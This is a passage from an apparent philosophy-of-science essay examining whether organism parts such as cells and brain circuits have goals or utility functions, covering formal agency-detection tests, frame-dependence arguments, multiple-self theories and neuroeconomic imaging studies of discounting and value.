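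In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) answer that biologists have explained such behaviour in planarians, bacteria and regenerating tissue without mentioning intentions or inner representations. They accept that attributing intentions can help people think about an organism, but say it often kept earlier researchers from seeing the underlying mechanisms.

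A system can have a goal in Levin's sense even when we know exactly how it works, as we do with a thermostat. But as biologists learn more about a tissue, a mechanical description may become easy to use. Giving the tissue a goal would then help us less, and the case for doing so would weaken even though the tissue hadn't changed. Levin can accept this because he says estimates of a system's intelligence depend partly on the observer. Anyone who thinks a tissue either has a goal or doesn't will find it harder to accept.

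Desmond raises a related problem for every account that defines agency by goals. In cybernetics, a goal is an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points and to return to after a disturbance. But feedback can be just a set of commands, such as "if you are too far away, move closer", which natural selection could have built into the organism. If selection explains the behaviour, Desmond argues, we don't need agency to explain it too. For example, a planarian could have a fixed response to each kind of wound and no target shape.

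Supporters of the predictive view can reply that selection explains how planarians came to regrow their heads, while the goal predicts what a particular piece will do next. This reply is good only if the goal is easier to use than the list of commands. An experimenter could compare the goal with the list by giving the worm an injury that its ancestors are unlikely to have met. The experimenter could also alter the supposed setpoint and see whether the cells build the new shape without further help.

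Levin also wants biologists to stop putting quotation marks around words like "knows" when they write about simple systems, because he sees only differences of degree. Some philosophers think such words can't apply to a part at all, but someone who agrees with them could still use a cybernetic goal to predict what a tissue will do.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Suppose a cell is in the middle of a narrow channel and can move left or right. Experimenters run 20 trials, putting food at the left end in ten of them and at the right end in the other ten, in random order. The cell moves towards the food in 18 trials, nine on each side.

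A goal model says that the cell is trying to reach the food but goes the wrong way a tenth of the time. It gives a probability of 0.9 to what happened in 18 trials and 0.1 to what happened in the other two. A device model says that the cell ignores the food, and gives a probability of 0.5 to what happened in every trial. To compare the models, we add up the natural logarithms of these probabilities:

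Goal model: 18 ln 0.9 + 2 ln 0.1 = −6.5

Device model: 20 ln 0.5 = −13.9

The difference is about 7.36, so the results are e^7.36, or about 1,570, times as probable under the goal model.

It matters that the food moved, because if it had been on the left in all 20 trials, a model in which the cell went left 90% of the time would have predicted the results as well as the goal model did. Since the food was on each side equally often, the cell went left ten times and right ten times, and no model with a fixed preference for one side could do better than 0.5.

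The odds also depend on what we believed beforehand. If we thought the two models equally likely, we should now be about 99.9% confident in the goal model. If we had given it one chance in a thousand, we should be about 61% confident. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds between agents and devices as groups. Within each group, they suggest favoring simpler descriptions by halving the starting probability for each extra binary digit of length. If we applied the same rule between our two models, a goal description 11 digits longer than the device description would start 2,048 times less probable, which would outweigh the evidence from the trials.

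A better device model could also remove the goal model's advantage. A model in which a reflex moves the cell towards the stronger smell, but fails a tenth of the time, predicts the trials exactly as well as the goal model does. A goal model's success against a poor device model is therefore weak evidence that a part has a goal.

Orseau and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing many possible devices with many possible goals. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its moves based on what was directly in front of the triangle and the direction of the triangle's last move. There were 24 combinations of these, with four moves available in each, which gives over 100 trillion devices that always make the same move in the same situation. The test also allowed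 for occasional departures from the rule.

The test favoured a device by more than 200 million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. It favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle reached a balloon in 66 steps, though it could have done so in 36. A part therefore needn't be efficient to count as having a goal.

Another path went towards one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. The log-likelihood of this path was −64.5 for devices, −92.1 for agents with a fixed goal and −30.3 for agents that could change goals. The test therefore classifies the path as a device's if the observer assumes that agents have fixed goals, and as an agent's if the observer assumes they can change goals. This is a problem when applying the test to a person who plans to work and then watches television, because the result could depend on the same assumption.

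The test also measures only how well each group explains the path relative to the other. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the test gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither group explained its path well. Giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have predicted the moves slightly better than either group did.

### Changing what the actions do

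The test in *Agents and Devices* uses only what a system actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this can make an accident look like a goal. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, as if it wanted to stop the water. An agent that wanted to stop the water would do something else if the pipe were wider, but the rock would stay the same. They propose that agents are systems that would change how they behave if their actions affected the world differently.

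In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the floor is icy, so the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time. If it sets off to the right, it finds cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the ice gets worse and the mouse ends up on the opposite side three-quarters of the time, setting off to the left gives it the 70% chance. A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will then switch to the left, while one that merely has a habit of going right will keep setting off to the right.

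The method can also distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. Suppose experimenters make the cheese equally easy to find wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

We could use this approach to separate the two explanations of our cell. Suppose the floor of the channel moves backwards faster than the cell can crawl, so that crawling towards the food carries it away. A cell with a simple smell reflex would keep crawling towards the food, while a cell that was trying to reach the food, and could learn, would turn around. If the cell doesn't turn, it may have no such goal, or it may be unable to learn what its movements do. Kenton and colleagues' method requires a system that can learn about the change, and many parts of an organism probably can't.

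A thermostat fails their test because, if someone converted its heater to a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They say the same about artificial learners, since the training process adapts to a new environment but the trained system usually doesn't. By this reasoning, our feeding circuit would fail alone but might pass if we included the natural selection that shaped it. That brings the predictive view close to the view that a part's goal is its design objective, and it places much of the part's goal-directedness outside the part.

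Their most useful example for our question is an artificial learner with two parts. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses these predictions to choose an action. Suppose the critic predicts 3 for going left and 5 for going right, the actor goes right, and the actual reward is 4. The actor's utility is the predicted reward of its action, which is 5. The critic's utility is minus the square of its error, which is −1. A higher prediction for going right would raise the actor's utility but lower the critic's.

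The test finds two agents with different utility functions when it is applied to the full set of variables. If we leave out the critic's predictions and look only at the actions, their effects and the reward, it finds one agent that wants reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, but they warn against a mixed description that treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mechanism. That description would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, although the two parts together are.

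The test can fail to separate parts that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a human and a robot with the same utility function, it assigned all their decisions to one agent. If our feeding and alarm circuits both aimed at the animal's fitness, the test might treat them as one agent too, even though they have different information and push the animal in opposite directions.

### Measuring how goal-directed a part is

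These tests sort systems into agents and non-agents, but Dennett's idea allows for degrees of agency. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better we predict its choices if we assume it is pursuing a particular goal than if we guess at random. They allow for mistakes in pursuing the goal, and choose the error rate that best fits the system's choices.

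A mouse with two ways to go heads towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal model has an average log-probability of −0.50 per choice, and random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Our cell scores 0.37, the earlier 7.36 divided by 20 trials.

Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, as it should. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score as highly as one that always reached it, because they are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such a mouse could be given a negative score instead.

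The score doesn't measure effort or desire. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff, and it behaved optimally. When the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the agent's score for that goal fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. A part that keeps some quantity within a range that is easy to stay within could likewise get a low score while doing its job perfectly.

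The choice of variables matters even more. If we let a part's own movements count as its goal, any part that always responds in the same way gets the highest possible score for wanting to move exactly as it does. If we leave out the variable it is pursuing, its score may be far too low. The measure also requires access to the environment, to find out what would have happened if the part had behaved differently.

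Rajcic and Søgaard add that methods like this treat the rest of the world as if it didn't respond to the agent. They imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best choice depends on the other's. Models that include this mutual influence quickly become too large to compute. The same problem would arise for most parts of an organism, since cells and brain circuits constantly respond to one another.

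Other researchers have tried to include beliefs, which the intentional stance needs as much as desires. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical account of when we can interpret a system as having states that combine something like belief with something like desire. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check, without comparing predictions, whether a system's physical workings are consistent with those of a rational agent that can't observe everything relevant, updates its beliefs and acts on them.

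Suppose our earlier animal has a single circuit for both food and danger, with the same risks and payoffs as before. The circuit detects a faint smell that is twice as likely when a predator is near. The chance of a predator then rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and the average value of eating falls from 1.2 to −0.7. To pass such a check, the circuit would need an internal state that changed with this probability, and it would have to stop promoting eating when it detected the smell.

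Looking inside a part might also show what it is pursuing, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest for artificial networks. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its connection strengths. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that so many inner arrangements can serve the same goal that the goal leaves no distinctive trace. But connection strengths are only one kind of internal evidence, and neuroscientists usually look at activity. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress towards a goal, though the study also suggests that an animal can pursue a goal without representing it.

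### Whether the answer depends on the observer

All these methods require an observer to decide where the part begins and ends and what to record about it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no way around this. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. Each of these, they say, depends on a choice that the observer could have made differently:

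- **Boundary:** A person using a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a feeding circuit to include the cells that detect food, or to leave them out.
- **Source of action:** Whether a system causes its own behaviour depends on which variables we put in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues also say of their test.
- **Goal:** We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour at all, because every option is then equally good. We need some further principle to rule out such goals.
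- **Adaptation:** A circuit that always responds to food in one way and to danger in another is adapting if we count any change in its output. It isn't if we count only changes in the rule it follows.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It says that when we call something an agent, we leave out some of the physical links between it and the rest of the world. Either a person or the wind could compress a gas, and we call the person an agent because our account starts with her decision and ignores what led to it. In the same way, a circuit might look like an agent to a psychologist who starts from its signals and like a mechanism to a neuroscientist who traces their causes.

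*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency depend on someone's perspective, so it can't be an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead to sort systems into three classes by how they process information, where only systems in the highest class can be agents. But this classification depends on how a system handles information from outside, so someone still has to decide where the system's boundary is.

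We can also accept the observer's role and reply that a pattern can be real even if only some descriptions show it. If we record our cell's movements as "left" and "right", we get ten of each in no obvious order, like a series of coin tosses. If we record them as "towards the food" and "away from the food", we get 18 and 2. A cell that ignored the food would do that well only about once in 5,000 sets of 20 trials. The observer chose the description that revealed the pattern, but that choice didn't make the cell follow the food.

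An observer who tried thousands of descriptions after the experiment would probably find one that fitted by luck, so the observer should fix the description first and then run new trials. The case for calling the broken thermostat an agent would also be much weaker, because "it always gives the same output" predicts everything that the supposed goal does. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing between descriptions, though they leave open which principles are defensible.

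If we judge descriptions by how well they predict, we may be left with several good ones, even before we ask which goal fits a part best. We can treat the learner with an actor and a critic as one agent to predict where it will go, and as two to explain why its predictions improve.

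## The view that only the whole organism has a utility function

Even if treating a part as an agent helps us predict it, the utility function might still belong only to the whole. Foxall takes this view. He accepts that the brain has an impulsive system and an executive one, and that a person can have conflicting interests, but denies that a system or an interest can have a utility function. He describes someone who plans at breakfast to work and then watches television in the evening as "one person or agent with conflicting interests".

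### One person in changing circumstances

Foxall disagrees with Ross, who counts a new utility function as a new agent. Foxall argues that if the planner at breakfast and the viewer at eight o'clock were separate selves, neither would be bound by the other's decisions, and it would be hard to explain why anyone felt torn. He concludes that the same person must persist from morning to evening.

On Foxall's account, her situation changes during the day. In the morning the television programme is hours away, and in the evening she only has to press a button. Psychologists call the rewards and punishments that follow from each action in a given situation the contingencies of reinforcement. When these change, her preferences and her utility function change too. But she can perform only one behaviour at a time, and Foxall regards her utility function as the outcome of that behaviour, so he concludes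 that she has only one utility function at a time. Different contingencies compete to influence her, as do different tendencies in her nervous system, but neither the contingencies nor the tendencies are agents.

The argument from conflict shows that something lasts all day, but it needn't be an agent. A new government inherits its predecessor's debts and may resent them. The two governments conflict because they control the same country, one after the other. Similarly, the woman could leave the television's power cable with a neighbour at breakfast and pay for a taxi to fetch it in the evening. This requires one body and one bank account, but two successive agents could share both. Foxall recognises this gap, since he says that the organism exists at both times but still asks whether the organism or its interests should count as the agent. He chooses the organism partly because he thinks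 a second agent is unnecessary metaphysics.

The feeling of being torn gives him a better argument. At eight o'clock the woman may feel drawn to her work and to the television at the same time, and one person seems to feel both. Two sub-agents that each felt only their own desire wouldn't explain this.

Changed circumstances don't fully explain the conflict, however, because her ranking of what to do this evening differs between breakfast and the evening itself. That is why she might get rid of the cable. Her preference for going out with a coat in winter and without one in summer involves no such conflict, since even in summer she prefers to wear a coat in December and doesn't try to stop herself from doing so. Foxall can accept this because he says that the utility function itself changes. He and Ross then agree that there is one organism with a series of utility functions, but they disagree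 about whether to count agents by organisms or by functions, which no observation of the woman's behaviour could settle.

### Whether one action requires one evaluator

The interests Ainslie describes are harder for Foxall to deal with because they are present at the same time. Foxall's argument about them depends on inferring a single utility function from a single behaviour.

One action could result from several evaluators with different rankings, just as the rope in a tug of war moves in only one direction at a time even though two teams are pulling it. People also do several things at once, such as talking while driving. Foxall could count everything a person does at one moment as a single complex behaviour, but we still wouldn't know how many evaluators produced it.

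A single action also reveals too little to determine a utility function. If the woman watches television when she could have worked or done housework, television gets the highest number, but we can't tell whether work ranks above housework. We would need to know what she would do if the television were broken. Her utility function at eight o'clock therefore covers many choices she never makes, and either one evaluator or several could produce them.

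Foxall has a separate argument that something independent of both the impulsive and executive systems must settle conflicts between them, just as a judge must be independent of the lawyers on both sides. Bundling, for example, requires a person to imagine a series of later rewards, add up their values and compare the total with the reward in front of her. He argues that neither system can do this alone. He assigns this task to the "Reflective Mind", the psychologist Keith Stanovich's term for the level of thinking that sets goals and starts reasoning about imaginary situations.

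He also draws on research that looked for opposites among the components of the impulsive and executive systems. Planning, attention, inhibition and valuing the future each had an impulsive opposite, but self-insight and emotional regulation did not. Foxall takes this as a reason to move those two abilities out of the executive system. But lacking an opposite doesn't show that an ability has authority over the others. Some conflicts are also settled without a judge, as in a tug-of-war, and in Alonso and colleagues' model a simple rule for sharing resources settles much of the conflict.

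Foxall also faces a problem because he locates agency in the Reflective Mind. If the Reflective Mind is one component of the person, then a part is the agent, rather than the whole person. If it is just the person thinking, it doesn't explain how she resolves the conflict. Foxall warns that models like his can add unobservable processes without firm evidence.

### Whether a brain region can want anything

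Foxall's other reason for rejecting sub-agents is that beliefs and desires belong to persons. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed a general version of this objection in 2003. They argued that neuroscientists commit a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) when they describe the brain as having psychological attributes that make sense only for a whole creature.

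If a woman goes to the fridge, asks what's for dinner and is pleased when it arrives, we say she wants food. A group of neurons can't do any of this. Bennett and Hacker therefore hold that the statement "her neurons want food" has no clear meaning, so it is neither true nor false. No experiment could support it until someone gave it a meaning.

Dennett replied that he had distinguished persons from their sub-personal parts in 1969, and he agreed that parts don't have beliefs and desires in the full sense. But he thought they could have something like reduced versions of them. Scientists can then explain an intelligent person by dividing her into less intelligent parts, and dividing those again, until the remaining parts are simple enough to be machines. He thought we should judge whether this way of talking is useful by the science it produces, not in advance by the ordinary rules for using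 words like "want". Foxall explicitly disagrees with Dennett on this.

Bennett and Hacker's objection is strong against anyone who uses "want" in its everyday sense, but much weaker against Ross, who gives a firm a utility function without supposing that the firm feels greedy. He needs only a pattern of behaviour that the function describes. Dennett's reply succeeds only where the reduced kind of wanting helps to predict or explain something. Attributing it to a feeding circuit that responds to food in one fixed way adds very little.

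In *Neuroeconomics*, the economist John Davis (2010) turns the objection against researchers who put one body in a scanner and assume that they are studying one agent. He calls this a form of the mereological fallacy. That stretches the term, since Bennett and Hacker used it for crediting a part with what belongs to the whole, but his main point doesn't depend on the label. If the brain consists of many partly independent structures, he argues, someone has to explain how they come to act as one individual, because defining the individual by her own characteristics assumes that they do.

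Davis finds an explanation in Ross's work. Groups of neurons in the same body all depend on its survival, so they usually gain by coordinating. Together they then interact with other people, and these interactions help to make the person a distinct individual. On this account, a person may achieve a single utility function to a greater or lesser extent.

### One agent who finds temptation costly

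Economists can explain inner struggle while treating the person as a single agent, as Gul and Pesendorfer do in their model of temptation. According to *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* (Harrison and Ross, 2010), Gul and Pesendorfer designed the model to cover procrastination, addiction and similar behaviour without positing any agents inside the person.

Their evidence comes from choices between sets of options. An ordinary consumer never pays to remove an option, because she can ignore it. In the earlier example, by contrast, the evening was worth 10 to the woman with only work available and 5 with both work and television, and it would be worth 4 with only television. An observer who found that she ranked the three sets in this order could infer that she would resist the television, but with effort. If television were tempting enough for her to give in, she would value having both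 options no more than having television alone.

In this model, only resisting the most tempting option lowers her utility. Suppose we add a video game with an ordinary value of 3 and a temptation value of 4. The woman still works and still ends up with 5. If television and the game each had a sub-agent that she had to resist separately, lowering her utility by 5 and 4, she would end up with 1 and would pay to have the game removed too. Such a payment would count against this version of the model, but it wouldn't prove that she had two sub-agents. A single agent who didn't know which option would tempt her more that evening might also pay to remove both.

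Drew Fudenberg and David Levine modelled a patient self in a game with a series of impulsive selves, and showed that the game could be rewritten as a decision by one agent who loses utility by exercising self-control. So Gul and Pesendorfer's model is evidence that we don't need sub-agents to describe temptation, but not that people have none. The temptation values in their model form a utility function in the sense of a rule that gives each option a number, though the model doesn't assign that function to any part of the person.

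Harrison and Ross think the data on how people spend and save over time are not yet good enough to choose between the approaches. They also reject Gul and Pesendorfer's broader claim that economists should study what people choose and ignore the processes that produce their choices. Even if economists accepted that limit on what their subject covers, we couldn't infer from it how many evaluators a brain contains.

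### Carrying information about a value and having one

Suppose that a group of neurons fires faster the more a woman values a drink. A neuroscientist could recover her ranking of drinks from the firing rates. But this wouldn't show that the neurons prefer one drink to another, because they might carry information about her preferences without having any of their own.

Caplin and Dean's work on dopamine shows how precisely researchers can test what information a signal carries. Roughly, a reward prediction error is the reward that someone gets minus the reward that she expected. Caplin and Dean asked what any signal of this error would have to be like, whatever numbers the brain gives to rewards and however it forms expectations. They arrived at three conditions:

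- If one prize produces a larger response than another when both could come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that could yield both.
- If a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, the same must be true of every other prize that both lotteries could yield.
- All fully expected prizes must produce the same response.

The table shows how a signal could fail, using a lottery that pays $10 or nothing. It compares a prediction error with a signal that registers only how surprising the outcome is.

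| Chance of winning | Prediction error after a win | Prediction error after a loss | Surprise after a win | Surprise after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | +1 | −9 | 1 | 9 |

The prediction error is always higher after a win than after a loss, and it is higher for the 50% lottery than for the 90% lottery whether the person wins or loses. The surprise signal follows neither pattern. It is larger after a loss than after a win only in the 90% lottery, and moving from the 50% to the 90% lottery lowers the response to a win but raises the response to a loss.

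In 2010 Robb Rutledge, working with Dean, Caplin and Glimcher, tested the conditions on brain-imaging data. Activity in several areas met the conditions, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. Activity in the anterior insula did not, which ruled out every prediction-error model of that activity. It may instead have reflected how much an outcome stood out.

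When a signal meets the conditions, we can give each prize a number so that better prizes produce larger responses. These numbers resemble a utility function, but the striatum was responding to prizes, not choosing among them. Before saying that the striatum has its own values, we would want evidence that its activity steers the person towards the prizes with the highest numbers, and continues to do so by another route when the usual one stops working.

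Disagreement between a person and her neurons wouldn't be enough to show that the neurons have preferences of their own. Suppose the neurons' responses rank television above work, while she chooses work over television. The neurons might have a different preference, or they might carry inaccurate information about hers, just as a speedometer can read too high without having any preference about the car's speed.

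*The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, people made choices about delayed and risky rewards, some for themselves and some for another person. The more a person valued the chosen option over the rejected one, the more active the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was and the less active the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex was. If the first pattern showed that a region preferred the chosen option, the second would seem to show that a neighbouring region preferred the rejected one. A simpler reading is that both regions carry information about the comparison. The same areas also tracked value when the analysis pooled the choices people made for themselves and for others.

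Ross could answer that an agent is whatever a utility function describes, so having values requires nothing more than being described by one. But he also requires an agent's behaviour to change as things become scarcer. A signal that represents the value of a drink may not meet this requirement, because it needn't do anything to obtain one.

### Whether the brain has separate patient and impatient systems

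The best-known brain-imaging evidence for separate evaluators comes from an experiment that Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen published in 2004. They scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger one that would arrive at least two weeks after the smaller. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, with delays from none to six weeks. Afterwards, each person received the reward from one of their choices, picked at random.

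McClure and his colleagues based their experiment on Laibson's formula, which applies an extra discount to every delayed reward. They predicted that regions closely connected to the dopamine system would give extra weight to immediate rewards, and that the lateral prefrontal cortex and related areas would process rewards at any delay.

The ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex were more active when one option was money that day than when both were delayed. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active whatever the delay, and more so when the choice was difficult. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, the lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were more active than the first three areas. When people took the money that day, the two groups of areas were about equally active.

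These results are consistent with a contest between an impatient system and a patient one, but the scanner didn't measure two opposing rankings. McClure and his colleagues assumed that the first group of areas, when engaged, would nearly always favour the earlier reward. They also said their prediction about people's choices didn't require a system's activity to reflect the value it gave to an option. The lateral and parietal areas might have been calculating for the whole person, without having their own preference for waiting.

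Another problem is that immediate rewards are usually worth more to people, so any region that tracked value would tend to respond more to a choice that included one. McClure and his colleagues tried to remove this effect by assuming that people discounted money at a constant 7.5% a week. At that rate, $20 in two weeks is worth about $17 today. But to someone with a hyperbolic discount curve and a k of 0.05 per day, it is worth only $11.80. Using the same rate for everyone would leave part of the difference in value in that person's data.

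McClure, Ericson and colleagues later found the same pattern in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (2007), when they had thirsty people choose between small amounts of juice or water with delays of minutes. This suggests that the original result wasn't peculiar to money, but it doesn't by itself show whether the brain areas have preferences.

In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), Kable and Glimcher reported evidence against separate systems. People chose between a fixed sum available immediately and a later sum whose size and delay varied. Kable and Glimcher estimated a discount rate for each of the ten people they scanned and used it to calculate how much that person valued each delayed reward. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value.

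The earlier experiment had assigned these areas to the impatient system. The immediate sum never changed, so an area that valued only immediate money would have had nothing to track. The result is therefore good evidence that these areas don't respond only to immediate rewards. It also fits Glimcher's view that the brain puts different rewards on one scale before a person chooses.

Kable and Glimcher's result doesn't rule out separate evaluators at an earlier stage. In the earlier example of two exponential discounters, the patient one values 100 in a day and a half at 85.4, the impatient one values it at 3.2, and the person's value is the average, 44.3. A scan of an area carrying the average would show the person's value but not the two values behind it. So the result counts much more against one proposed location for an impatient sub-agent than against sub-agents in general.

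Harrison and Ross question the evidence on both sides. A related paper by Glimcher, Kable and Kenway Louie compared estimated discounted values with brain activity as if the estimates were exact. Harrison and Ross say this makes such results look more certain than they are, though they find the paper's hypothesis plausible. They also cite Glimcher's objection that the supposedly emotional areas are active in other tasks, including when people express ordinary preferences. Activity there therefore can't show on its own that emotion or impatience is involved.

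They add that recent studies find that exponential discounting is more common than hyperbolic. This finding conflicts with the evidence Ainslie reviews. If it is right, most people do not show the kind of reversals that two neural discounters were supposed to explain.

Pooled results from many experiments support Kable and Glimcher's view more than their rivals'. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* found that choosing the smaller, sooner reward and tracking subjective value involved largely overlapping areas, including the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. No area was consistently more active when people chose the larger, later reward. This is some evidence against a separate brain system for patient choices, though differences between tasks or small samples could also explain why no consistent area was found.

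A brain region might also affect patience without ranking rewards, much as a reminder about a deadline can make someone work without having any preferences of its own. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports experiments that used magnetic stimulation on a region towards the back of the brain. The results suggest that this region helps people wait by keeping their attention on their own future.

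Different brain areas may also represent different components of a single value. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* reviews evidence that the brain represents the utility of a reward separately from the discount for delay, but says that researchers don't agree on what each region contributes. An area that represented only the discount wouldn't be an impatient agent, because it couldn't rank two rewards without information about their size.

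Evidence for two neural discounters would be stronger if researchers found two brain areas that ranked the same rewards in opposite orders at the same time, and if disrupting either area shifted the person's choices towards the other area's ranking. Foxall could still say that the areas were competing tendencies in one agent. He accepts separate impulsive and executive systems but denies that they have utility functions.

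### Whether the whole person has one utility function

The opposite objection to Foxall is that the brain contains several competing value signals and never combines them into a consistent ranking. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed in 2012 that decisions come from a consensus distributed across the brain, with no central place where a single value determines the choice. If so, the whole organism might not have a utility function either.

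Value signals in many brain areas aren't enough to establish that each area has its own utility function, because the areas may all carry copies of the same ranking. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2012) note in *Prefrontal and Striatal Activity Related to Values of Objects and Locations* that many areas involved in planning movements represent the values of the outcomes that different actions would bring. In the monkey recordings reported in *Autocorrelation structure at rest predicts value correlates of single neurons*, three prefrontal areas carried very similar signals of the chosen option's value while the monkeys were choosing, though single neurons varied widely within each area.

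Signals that represent different things support this view better. Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, review evidence that one prefrontal area learns how rewarding objects are, another learns how rewarding actions are, and another predicts what will happen without regard to its value. In their example, as a thirsty animal drinks at a waterhole, the value it attaches to the waterhole should rise because the place has provided water, while the value of drinking should fall because the animal is less thirsty. The two values move in opposite directions but don't conflict, because one applies to the place and the other to the act of drinking.

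Whether the animal has one utility function depends on how its brain combines such signals. Soltani and Koechlin report several experiments in which people seemed to add separate scores for a reward's value and its probability, rather than multiply value by probability as expected utility requires. In one model they discuss, the brain first adjusts each score to the range of available options so that it can add them.

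An invented example shows how this could make choices inconsistent. Suppose a woman divides each gamble's chance of winning by the highest chance on offer, divides its prize by the largest prize on offer, and adds the results:

| Gamble | Score when only A and B are available | Score when C is also available |
|---|---|---|
| A: 80% chance of $30 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| B: 50% chance of $60 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
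| C: 5% chance of $150 | not available | 1.06 |

She chooses B when only A and B are available, but A when C is available too, because the large prize in C makes the difference between $30 and $60 count for less. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, so no single utility function over these gambles can describe them. Decoys affect people's choices in a broadly similar way, but the experiments that Soltani and Koechlin review don't show that people make this particular reversal, which would depend on exactly how the brain adjusts the scores.

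Fumagalli (2013), in *THE FUTILE SEARCH FOR TRUE UTILITY*, doubts that economists should base their theories on any quantity in the brain. If this doubt is justified, finding several value signals in the brain wouldn't count against a utility function for the whole person, since economists infer that function from the person's choices. Inconsistent choices like those in the table would still count against it.

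Orderly behaviour in a market doesn't show that each person in it is consistent. Harrison and Ross describe simulations in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had simulated traders bid at random, except that they couldn't buy above their maximum price or sell below their cost. These markets were about as efficient as markets with human traders. Much of the order that an economist might have credited to the traders came from the rules of trading.

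Foxall could say that gamble C changes the woman's circumstances and therefore her utility function. This would preserve the claim that she has one function at a time. But if each new set of options can change her function, the function that describes her choice between A and B can't predict her choice when C is added. It would be no more useful for predicting her behavior than a list of her past choices.

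## Whether behaviour can show which utility function a part has

A utility function can be empty even if it never changes, because we can say of any part that it ranks whatever it does above everything else. If a stone stays put on a hillside, we can give staying a utility of 1 and moving a utility of 0, and the stone maximises its utility perfectly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) construct a function like this for anything that responds to each situation in a fixed way, giving 1 to the action it takes in that situation and 0 to every other action.

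Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about a part by saying only that it maximises one. This is the triviality problem. To make a claim that behaviour can test, we have to specify four things before observing the part: where it begins and ends, what else it could do, what information it has, and what its utility depends on. Suppose we had said beforehand that a stone's utility was higher the lower it lay, and that it could roll downhill. If it then stayed put, that would have counted against our claim. But if it couldn't have rolled, staying put was its only option, and every utility function is consistent with that.

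### Three possible goals for one circuit

Suppose a circuit in an animal's brain receives readings from a blood-sugar sensor. When the reading is low, the circuit sends a signal that makes the animal eat. When the reading returns to normal, the signal stops. We could credit the circuit with any of three goals:

- It wants to send the feeding signal when the reading is low, and to stay silent otherwise.
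- It wants the sensor to read normal.
- It wants the animal's blood sugar to be normal.

In an intact animal, these goals predict the same behaviour. Blood sugar falls, the reading falls with it, the circuit signals, the animal eats, and both blood sugar and the reading recover. Watching more meals would not show which goal the circuit has, because the reading always follows the blood sugar and the signal always leads to food. The goal of sending the signal is also the trivial function, since it gives the highest number to whatever the circuit does.

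To separate the goals, experimenters have to break the links between these events. They could cut the circuit's output, so that the signal no longer makes the animal eat. Or they could clamp the sensor, which means holding its reading fixed whatever happens in the blood. Suppose the circuit also has a second output, which it rarely uses, that makes the liver release stored sugar. Suppose too that it has a second source of information about blood sugar, and that it can learn what its outputs do. The goals then predict different behaviour:

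| Experiment | Wants to send the signal | Wants a normal reading | Wants normal blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Signals until the reading is normal | Signals until the reading is normal | Signals until the reading is normal |
| Cut the feeding output when blood sugar is low | Keeps signalling | Turns to the liver | Turns to the liver |
| Clamp the sensor at normal while blood sugar falls | Stays silent | Stays silent | Signals |

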